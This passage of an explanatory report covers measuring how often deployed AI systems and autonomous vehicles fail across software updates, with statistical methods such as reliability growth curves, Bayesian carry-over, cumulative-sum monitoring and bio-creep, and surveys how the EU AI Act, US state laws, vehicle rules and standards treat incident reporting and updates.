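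Driving 24 million miles without a serious crash supports the claim that the new version is safer than human drivers. They would have about five serious crashes over that distance on the same roads, and a version as dangerous as they are would have less than a 1 per cent chance of having none. But the same record is weak evidence about whether the update made the cars worse. A version with twice its predecessor's crash rate would have a 59 per cent chance of a clean six weeks, and one with ten times the rate would still have a 7 per cent chance. A record without deaths wouldn't show that the version is safer than human drivers either, because they would average only 0.26 deaths in 24 million miles at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

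Pooling eleven versions gives 264 million miles, but the pooled rate describes the latest version only if the versions are alike. If the latest version were ten times as dangerous as each of the other ten, the pooled rate would be less than a fifth of the latest version's true rate.

The dilemma concerns rare failures. At Waymo's rate, each version would have about 16 crashes with any injury, enough to reveal a large change.

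### Starting again with each version

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, its document collection or its tools change. On the strictest reading, no evidence from earlier versions counts. After six weeks without a serious crash, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.125 serious crashes per million miles, eleven times the pooled estimate. The bound would never get tighter, however many years the fleet drove safely, because the count would restart every six weeks.

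This rule also gives operators a reason to put off repairing a hazard, because they lose their good record when they repair it.

Pan and colleagues ask for retesting only of what a change affects, which works when a system has separable parts. If an airline changes the tool that its chatbot uses to issue refunds, the airline can retest refunds and keep its evidence about baggage questions. It can't limit retesting this way after retraining the model, because the same weights produce every answer and nobody can list the behaviours that stayed the same.

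When a product has heavy traffic and its failures are common, measuring the new version from scratch takes little time. If an assistant handles 3,000 conversations a day, a week without failures supports an upper bound of one failure in 7,000 conversations.

### Fitting a curve through the repairs

A reliability growth model keeps the whole record but lets the failure rate change along a smooth curve. In the *power-law model*, the expected number of failures after exposure t is

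M(t) = a × t^b.

The failure rate is the slope of this curve, a × b × t^(b − 1), which equals b × M(t)/t. The current rate is therefore b times the average rate so far. If b is 1, the rate is constant, and if b is below 1, the system is improving.

The *Musa-Okumoto model*, which comes from software testing, uses

M(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt),

where λ₀ is the rate at the start. Its slope is λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt), which equals λ₀ × e^(−θM(t)). Each failure, once repaired, thus lowers the expected rate by about the same percentage. With θ = 0.02, each repair removes about 2 per cent of the remaining rate, and 35 repairs halve it.

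Waymo's airbag crashes show what such a model can add. If Waymo's earlier count still stands, its cars had 34 of these crashes in the first 71.1 million miles and 80 in 271.3 million. A power law through both points has

b = ln(80/34) / ln(271.3/71.1) = 0.64.

The pooled rate is 0.29 per million miles, so the current rate under the model is 0.64 × 0.29, or about 0.19. If the curve is right, this figure is more relevant to a passenger today than the pooled rate. Two data points can't test the curve, because a power law fits any two points exactly.

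The model's estimate also responds slowly to a bad update. Suppose the next version doubles the rate to 0.38 and has nine airbag crashes in its 24 million miles. Refitting the curve with the new total raises the estimate only from 0.19 to 0.20. The model assumes that repairs help on average, and nine crashes added to 80 are too few to shift the curve much.

California's disengagement records did not always follow such curves. Hong, Min and colleagues compared a flexible curve of their own with Musa-Okumoto and two other standard curves, scoring each for closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The flexible curve scored clearly better than all three for Waymo and Pony AI, and for Pony AI the standard curves departed visibly from the counts. Musa-Okumoto scored best for Zoox, but with θ at zero, which makes its rate constant. In simulations where the true rate changed several times,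 using data from more cars did little to reduce a standard curve's error.

Forecasting from such curves is even riskier. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that leaves out guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate of defect detection, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. With only three serious crashes, an analyst could not fit a curve for them at all.

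### Carrying over part of the evidence

An engineer may believe that an update probably preserved reliability without being sure. Suppose the old version completed a million runs without a failure. Starting from no knowledge, its expected failure probability is then about one in a million. The engineer is 99 per cent sure that the new version has the same failure probability as the old one. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the engineer knows nothing, so every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, with an average of 0.5. The expected failure probability of the new version is

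0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005.

A 1 per cent doubt has made the estimate 5,000 times worse. New runs without a failure reduce it quickly, because a version that fails half the time would soon show it. If the engineer knows nothing about the failure probability, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), and the expected failure probability after them is 1/(n + 2). The doubt therefore adds roughly

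0.01 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)]

to the estimate, which is about one in a million after 100 clean runs.

That speed depends on how often the engineer fears the system would fail after a harmful update. The last column below assumes exactly once in 1,000 runs.

| Clean runs of the new version | Expected failures per million runs, if a harmful update could have any failure probability | Expected failures per million runs, if a harmful update fails once in 1,000 |
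|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 11 |
| 10 | 77 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A prior that reflects fear of a subtle fault starts with a far lower estimate of the failure rate than a uniform prior does, but after 100 runs its estimate is five times as high. The uniform prior is less cautious than it looks, because it places nearly all the doubt on faults large enough for a short test to expose.

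Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, remove this choice. They extend conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior, from a single system to an old system and its replacement. The assessor states only what is known about the old system and a confidence c that the new one is no worse. One of their examples is replacing a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Regulators already use similar ideas. The FDA clears many devices as "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires that safety after a change be at least equivalent to what it was before.

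Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, and our confidence c that the new system is no worse is 90 per cent. Before any test of the new system, its expected failure probability in the worst case is about 10 per cent, because if it is worse, it might fail every time.

Testing improves the estimate, but less than one might expect. In the example below, the assessor has a full probability distribution for the old system's failure probability, with an average of about 1,000 failures per million demands. The second column shows the result of using this distribution as the prior for the new system, which is a common shortcut.

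| Clean demands on the new system | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case, certain that the new system is no worse | Worst case, 90 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 86 |

All entries are expected failures per million demands. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the shortcut's estimate is only a third of the worst case, so it isn't conservative even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. This happens because an improvement can make faults harder to find. Testing would probably have exposed a very bad old system, but the improvement might have made that system mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass the same test and still fail later.

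With 90 per cent confidence, the estimate never falls below 86. In the worst case, the 10 per cent doubt coincides with the possibilities in which the old system was most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues found that this lower limit disappears if the assessor is sufficiently confident that the old system had no faults and that the new one is no worse. That confidence may be defensible for a simple shutdown system, but it would not be credible for a large language model.

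Small differences in how a claim of improvement is worded can matter as much as the numbers. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) found that such claims only sometimes raise confidence substantially, and that beliefs that seem alike can support very different conclusions. For example, "the update fixes a known bug" and "the update is no worse on any kind of road" are both claims of improvement, but the first could be true even if the update introduced new bugs.

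### Releasing an update in stages

An operator can also limit how much a system is used on the basis of uncertain evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a system may operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. This amount, called the *confidence horizon*, is k times the operation already completed without a mishap, where k depends on the prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause one.

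For a 95 per cent chance of no mishap, P = 0.92 gives k = 5, P = 0.82 gives k = 1, and P = 0.5 gives k = 0.2. Bishop and colleagues calculate this for a growing fleet of one type of vehicle, but an operator could repeat the calculation for each update. Suppose the new software first drives 40,000 miles, 1 per cent of the fleet's weekly total. With P = 0.82, the software's total mileage may double at each stage, so it passes 4 million miles after seven more stages. With P = 0.5, the total may grow by only a fifth at each stage, so it takes 26 more stages to pass 4 million.

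If the fleet is growing, the horizon in months is less than k times the months elapsed so far. When vehicles join at a constant rate, total driving increases with the square of time, so a horizon of h months after t months satisfies (t + h)² / t² = k + 1. With k = 5, h is 1.45t, compared with 5t for a fleet of constant size.

The method adds little confidence over long periods. To be 95 per cent sure of no mishap over 100 times the past operation, the operator must start with a P of almost 0.95. Bishop and colleagues also do not expect substantial confidence that a car for ordinary roads has no dangerous faults, so they treat the calculation for such cars as an approximation for the early test period. Even then, the first 40,000 miles depend entirely on prior confidence, and other road users bear the risk if that confidence is misplaced.

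### Watching for a bad update

Carrying evidence over is safer if the operator will soon notice that it was wrong. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up small excesses that no single week would reveal. Let x be this week's number of failures and C the running total:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + x − k).

Each week, the running total C increases by the number of failures minus a fixed allowance k, and is set to zero if the result is negative. An alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold. Suppose reviewers grade the same number of an assistant's replies each week and normally find five failures, and the operator wants to detect a rise to ten. The best k is (10 − 5) / ln(10/5), or about 7.2. With a threshold of 10, weekly counts of 4, 7, 5, 9, 11 and 12 give totals of 0, 0, 0, 1.8, 5.6 and 10.4, so the alarm sounds in the sixth week.

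Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. At 10, false alarms come at least 1,000 weeks apart on average, and the chart takes about 3.6 weeks to detect a doubling. At 6.6, the gap between false alarms may be as short as 100 weeks, and detection takes about 2.4 weeks. In general, if the normal count is λ per week, the rate rises by a factor r and false alarms are to average at least A weeks apart, the delay is roughly

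ln A / [λ × (r ln r − r + 1)] weeks.

Applied to the fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, with Waymo's crash rates and A = 1,000, this gives the delays below.

| Crash | Normal number per week | Delay if the rate doubles | Delay if the rate rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 2.7 | 7 weeks | Under a week |
| Airbag deployment | 1.2 | 15 weeks | Under a week |
| Serious injury or death | 0.044 | About 8 years | 11 weeks |

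If the operator updated the system every six weeks, it would replace a version ten times as likely to cause serious injury before the chart detected the problem. Monitoring therefore has to rely on minor crashes, which are more common, and it protects people only if an update that increases serious crashes also increases minor ones.

Checking the data every day with an ordinary significance test creates a different problem. Each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so repeated checks will eventually produce one. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests that remain valid however often the analyst looks. The tests are meant to detect changes that raise the failure rate and ignore harmless ones.

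One simple test of this kind works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the claim is that at most one reply in 1,000 fails. The analyst starts with a score of 1, doubles it at each failure and multiplies it by 0.998/0.999 at each success. If the claim is true, the expected score never rises above 1, and the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore stop at any moment and reject the claim if the score has reached 20. If the true rate is two in 1,000, reaching that score takes about 7,700 replies.

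The test detects a rise in failures more slowly after a good start. If failures occur at exactly the permitted rate in the first 10,000 replies, the score typically falls to about 0.05, and a later doubling of the rate takes twice as long to detect. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this because its total can't fall below zero. An operator can also restart the test with each version, but with nearly nine updates a year and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, it should be prepared for one about every two years.

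Both methods assume that failures are independent. Repeated failures for a single customer could set off either alarm, so the operator should count affected users as well as failures. Pan and colleagues warn that simple drift tests are less reliable when successive observations depend on one another. They also suggest turning the data into a calibrated score before applying a sequential test, and choosing the method by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of late detection.

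### Judging the process that approves updates

An operator can make its claim about the process that produces and approves versions, rather than about each version separately. Littlewood and colleagues describe a two-stage model that researchers have advocated for nuclear safety. It treats the failure rates of several systems as draws from one distribution, which is estimated from the systems' records. A good process would produce mostly low rates, so there would be some reason to expect a low rate from a new system made by the same process, even before it has a record of its own.

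Littlewood and colleagues object that assessors can rarely justify the extra assumptions or show that the systems are similar enough. Versions of one product are more alike than separate products, but they are not independent draws, because each keeps most of the previous version.

The process record could supply the engineer's 99 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's track-record formula gives a confidence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, so 99 per cent takes 98 harmless updates, or about eleven years at one every six weeks. A product that changes nightly would reach 98 updates in 14 weeks, but with only one day of use to check each update for harm. For failures as rare as serious crashes, nobody would know which updates had been harmless, so the count of successes would be a guess.

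An operator can test its approval process directly by submitting deliberately damaged versions. If the process rejects 60 in a row, the rule of three puts its miss rate for that kind of damage below 5 per cent. The result applies to real harmful updates only if they are as easy to detect as the test versions.

Even a process that tests every update can let reliability decline, as can happen with treatments in medicine. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a permitted margin, so a slightly worse treatment can pass. YHEC's *Clinical Equivalence and Non Inferiority* (2021), a report by health economists, explains that a series of such approvals could end with a standard treatment no better than a placebo. This decline is called *bio-creep*, and a wider margin makes it more likely.

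Suppose an assistant fails in 1 per cent of conversations, and its operator accepts an update when 95 per cent confident that the failure rate has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. The operator grades 220,000 conversations from each version, so the estimated difference in failure rates has a standard error of 0.03 points. An update that raises the rate by 0.05 points will then pass about half the time. Ten of these updates, if accepted, raise the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, even though each passed a valid test against the version before it.

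*Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) reports simulations in which simple approval policies regularly led to bio-creep, a gradual loss of accuracy over a series of approved updates. Policies that limited the number or proportion of bad approvals controlled bio-creep and still let through most of the useful updates.

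The simplest protection is to compare every update with a fixed reference version as well as with the latest one. In the example, the total increase would soon exceed 0.1 points and further updates would fail. The operator has to run the reference and the update on the same recent requests, because the reference's old test results may reflect easier traffic. A reference that is many years old offers little protection, since an update could lose most of the improvements made since then and still match it. Using the version with the best measured result so far is stricter, but that result is probably partly due to luck.

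An operator can also set a total allowance for decline and divide it among updates. If the first update may use 0.05 points and each later update half as much as the one before, the permitted losses never add up to more than 0.1 points. But halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of graded conversations needed for the same test, so the fifth update would need more than 200 million from each version. A third policy is to require proof of improvement at regular intervals, which would delay harmless changes such as a move to cheaper hardware.

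### Systems that update themselves

Treating every self-update as a repair, with its own version number and an independent test, works for a system that proposes one update a month. Pan and colleagues would also have a person confirm changes with serious consequences. The rule is hard to apply when a system updates faster than evidence can be gathered on each version.

Suppose an assistant updates itself every night and has 3,000 conversations a day. Each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting fault that makes each conversation fail with probability p. A day without failures multiplies the odds that such a fault is present by about e^(−3,000p), and the next update raises them again. After many days without failures, the probability that the assistant has such a fault settles at a level that depends on p.

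| Failures the fault would cause | Probability of such a fault after many clean days |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% |

If a fault causes fewer than about one failure in 300,000 conversations, each update raises the probability that it is present by more than a day without failures lowers it. That probability therefore rises towards certainty, even if nobody ever sees a failure. To counter this, the operator can update less often, test more conversations between updates or make each update less likely to introduce a fault, but giving each update a version number does not help by itself.

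Some systems might change after every conversation, so they have no separate versions to compare. The operator could create versions by letting changes accumulate in a separate copy and releasing them once a week after a test. If learning has to take effect at once, the operator could instead give older evidence less weight. With 3,000 conversations a day, and each day's evidence counting for 90 per cent as much as the next day's, the weighted total never exceeds 30,000 conversations. Even if there were no failures, the operator could conclude only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. The 90 per cent figure is a judgement about how fast the system changes, and it is as hard to defend as the engineer's 1 per cent doubt.

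Self-updating also worsens bio-creep, because a system can try many changes and keep the one with the best score. If it tests 50 changes that make no difference, the best will typically look more than two standard errors better than the current version. An independent test on fresh tasks removes this bias, provided the system can't see those tasks or alter the test.

When copies of an AI system learn separately, their average failure rate no longer describes any one of them. If 1,000 assistants each learn from a different customer, update every night and have three conversations a day, each copy has about 1,100 conversations in a year, spread over hundreds of versions. At two minutes per change, a person would need about 33 hours to confirm one night's updates.

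The operator can instead estimate what share of the copies have become worse. If it gives a fixed set of tasks to 300 randomly chosen copies and none has declined, the rule of three puts the share of copies that have declined below 1 per cent. This estimate covers only declines that the tasks can reveal, and it doesn't identify which customers have the worse copies.

When copies of a system can differ instead of all updating at once, the operator can let a random half keep a proposed change and compare both halves over the same weeks, under the same traffic and with the same tools. Waymo could not do this with its flood update because it sent the update to every car within a day. If a change does harm in such a trial, it also reaches only half of the customers.

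## What standards and reporting rules require

Operators that compare versions of their AI systems usually do so voluntarily and keep the results to themselves. Laws and standards could make these comparisons routine if they defined failure, required companies to record how much their systems are used, prescribed a method of analysis and required the results to be published. None of the main AI laws and standards does all four.

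| Instrument | What counts as a failure | Exposure | Method of analysis | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No count required | Left to the company | Not required |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | No count required | Left to the company | Not required for incidents |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No count required | None | Not required for individual reports |
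| OECD reporting framework | AI incidents | No count required | None | Up to whoever adopts it |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Critical incidents | No count required | Left to the manufacturer | Not required |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Chosen by the company | Whatever its indicators need | Chosen by the company | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management of AI | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company | Not required |

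The US order on vehicle crashes leaves out exposure too, but NHTSA publishes the reports.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI safety components in regulated products. Article 72 requires the company that supplies such a system, its *provider*, to collect, document and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

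Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act requires companies to analyse their monitoring data but doesn't specify how. Suppose a provider finds 12 errors in 40,000 decisions by one version of its hiring software and three in 20,000 by the next. It could report that the number of errors fell by 75 per cent, that the error rate halved, or that the rate across both versions was 0.25 per 1,000 decisions. It could also report that chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about one time in five.

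The Act requires some of the data needed to calculate a failure rate. High-risk systems must log events automatically, so someone could count their decisions. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no numerical minimum and does not require them to publish a rate calculated from the logs. Incident reports go to different authorities depending on the type of system, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement that those authorities combine or publish them.

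The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems. The delay is 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The new deadline for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. The deadline for AI in regulated products is August 2028.

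The start date for monitoring and incident reporting is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* states that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. These articles are in a different chapter from the technical requirements, so the two dates could both be correct. But one purpose of the monitoring is to check compliance with those requirements, so there would be little to check until they apply.

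Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Measure 3.5 of the code calls for monitoring after release by several internal and external methods, but Mengesha and colleagues found that it also does not specify how to analyze the results. An incident report under the code should mention related patterns, such as data on near misses, but need not state how much people used the model.

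The EU could obtain a system's failure rate in individual cases. The Commission may demand any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and the AI Office may test a model itself through an API, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. National authorities can also order a company to fix a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A measured failure rate would be useful evidence for such an order, but the authority might have to collect the data first.

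### State laws and the OECD framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. Both apply to only a few developers of the most advanced models. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the reports to be made public, although from 2027 California's emergency services office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals.

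Those totals will be of little use for estimating how often models fail, because the laws cover mainly rare and extreme events. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If ten developers had no such incident in a year, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.3 incidents per developer per year. The laws are better suited to giving the state early warning of a disaster.

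Sources disagree about which jurisdictions require AI incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) had already listed China and South Korea as having such rules. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because China requires companies to report illegal content, which some people would not count as an incident.

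In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, to make reports from different countries comparable. Santoro described the framework as still in development in April 2026, and found that neither it nor the EU and US reporting rules had solved the problem of the missing denominator. Incident reports alone can't solve it, because companies don't file them for successful uses.

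### Vehicle rules and voluntary standards

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents that the system causes, correct any weaknesses they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle, which can withdraw that approval. The regulation does not require a crash rate per mile. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026.

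UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to requiring a failure rate. A company that follows it writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The company tests the claims in that argument with *safety performance indicators*, each of which combines a measurement with a threshold. For example, a company might claim that its cars brake needlessly at most once per 10,000 miles. If they do so 30 times in 100,000 miles, the claim is probably false and the company has to revisit the argument. Because each company chooses its own claims and thresholds, two companies can follow UL 4600 and produce rates that can't be compared.

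ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to decide for itself what to monitor and how to analyse the results. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has a process for measuring performance, not that its systems rarely fail. The standard may also cover different systems from the AI Act, since one analysis found that existing ISO standards and the Act define "AI system" differently.

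*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), reviews 87 papers, including that analysis, and draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Some did not know what to measure, and one complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results. When it came to monitoring whether systems keep working as intended, the category closest to a failure rate, participants were more concerned with finding good methods than with choosing what to measure. The report does not prescribe a method.

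NIST has two other drafts on evaluation. The first, on automated benchmark tests of language models, was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. The second, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open until 6 October. An organisation that follows the framework sets its own objectives, builds tests suited to its use of AI, runs them and examines the evidence. Better tests would help predict failures, but neither draft requires companies to count failures or exposure in service. NIST is also writing "zero drafts" on testing and documentation, which it will submit as proposals to standards bodies. These bodies usually change a proposal before it becomes a formal standard.

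### How the rules treat updates

The FDA lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance. A *predetermined change control plan* describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In February 2020 the agency authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan.

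Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a program that finds lung nodules if the new version catches at least 90 per cent of them. The new version catches 930 nodules in 1,000 test scans, with a 95 per cent interval of 91.4 to 94.6 per cent, so it passes. The fixed minimum protects against bio-creep below 90 per cent, but a program that used to catch 97 per cent could still get worse with every update until it reached the minimum.

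The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new *conformity assessment*, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count, even if the system keeps learning after release. The assistant that updates itself every night could therefore have hundreds of versions without a new assessment, though the provider would still have to monitor it.

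A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. Knowing how a system can fail is useful, but the new provider would also need to know how often each failure occurred and in how much use.

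| Rule | Evidence required after an update |
|---|---|
| FDA, change within an approved plan | Results of the tests described in the plan |
| FDA, significant change outside the plan | New application with evidence for the changed device |
| EU AI Act, planned change | Documentation prepared for the original assessment |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | New conformity assessment |
| California's SB 53, substantially modified frontier model | Public report that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk |
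| UN Regulation 156, vehicle software updates | Manufacturer's assessment of whether the update affects the vehicle's approval |

None of these rules requires a minimum amount of operation for the new version. This is sensible for a repair that removes a known danger, because the old version would go on causing harm during the wait. But an update can therefore meet every requirement before anyone has measured its failure rate in use. UN Regulation 156 provides for an identification number linking a vehicle's software to its approval, which could help analysts separate crashes by version.

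### A common record

Pan and colleagues propose public registries that list how many systems are in use, or how many task-hours or tool calls they have handled. They also want reporting standards to pair incident descriptions with exposure. If companies did this and also documented changes, as Pan and colleagues recommend, an airline's monthly record for its chatbot might look like the invented one below.

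| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Failure counted | False statement about fares or refunds | Same |
| Conversations | 210,000 | 190,000 |
| Failures | 42 | 78 |
| Failures that cost a customer money | 3 | 9 |
| Failures per 1,000 conversations | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Tools | Fare database, refund tool | Fare database, new refund tool |
| Corrective action | None | Old refund tool restored |

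The rate for the whole month is 0.30 per 1,000 conversations, which doesn't show the doubling. If failures are independent, chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference between the two versions. The new refund tool is an obvious possible cause, but the record isn't enough to prove it. To interpret the rates, an outsider would also need to know how the airline found the failures and how many it probably missed.

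The same form would not suit every use of AI. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on how a system is used, which makes common measurements difficult. A standard could set common headings and let each industry define its own failures and units of exposure. Analysts could then compare the failure rates of two airline chatbots, but not those of an airline chatbot and a sepsis model.

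### Objections to a common record

The most immediate objection is the burden on companies. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned administrative work, computing costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Counting use should take little extra work for a company that already bills customers by the call, but finding failures takes much more. If each conversation takes two minutes to read, reading a random sample of 1,000 takes 33 hours. Finding no failures in that sample would put the rate below 3 per 1,000, which is useful for a new product but too imprecise for the chatbot above. Regulators could therefore ask small companies for a modest sample and companies with millions of users for a larger one.

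Companies also treat usage figures as trade secrets because the figures reveal sales, and their contracts with business customers may prevent them from sharing data. They could give exact figures to a regulator and publish only a range. If a company has ten failures and reports handling between 300 and 500 million requests, the midpoint of 400 million is wrong by at most a third. With so few failures, chance alone leaves a nearly fourfold range for the expected number, so publishing a range of requests adds fairly little uncertainty. Waymo publishes its mileage, which suggests that disclosure need not ruin a business, but a company with a worse record would have more reason to refuse.

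Publishing failure counts puts users' privacy at less risk than publishing their conversations. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in incident reports could identify users even without their names, but a failure rate can be published without those details. The risk grows when a record divides users into small groups, as Santoro recommends for hospitals, with separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

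Five racial groups, two genders, four kinds of insurance and ten types of care make 400 combinations. If a hospital had 12 harmful events in 10,000 encounters, at least 388 combinations would have none, and reporting a combination with a single event might identify the patient. Publishing rates separately by race, gender, insurance and type of care would protect privacy better and give more stable rates, though it could miss a problem confined to one combination.

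A company can also lower its reported failure rate by changing what it counts. It might stop counting misleading answers that are literally true, or divide the number of failures by the number of model outputs instead of the number of decisions. A standard can prevent this by fixing what counts as a failure and what failures are divided by before the reporting period, and by requiring companies to recalculate old figures whenever either definition changes. Independent reviewers could then label a random sample of the logs. They would still have to check whether a company had added many trivial uses to the total it divides by, which lowers the rate without making any difficult task safer.

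Fixed definitions don't remove the incentive to hide failures. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely combine learning from mistakes with punishing them, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report voluntarily. US aviation has a separate confidential reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Similarly, AI regulators could collect mandatory failure counts themselves and have a separate body receive voluntary reports of near misses.

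The regulator would then need to check how many failures the mandatory counts miss. In the full version of their paper (2025), Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation authority's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of all reports and add details to another 7 per cent. For AI, hospitals, business customers and users could check a provider's count in a similar way if they know which version they were using.
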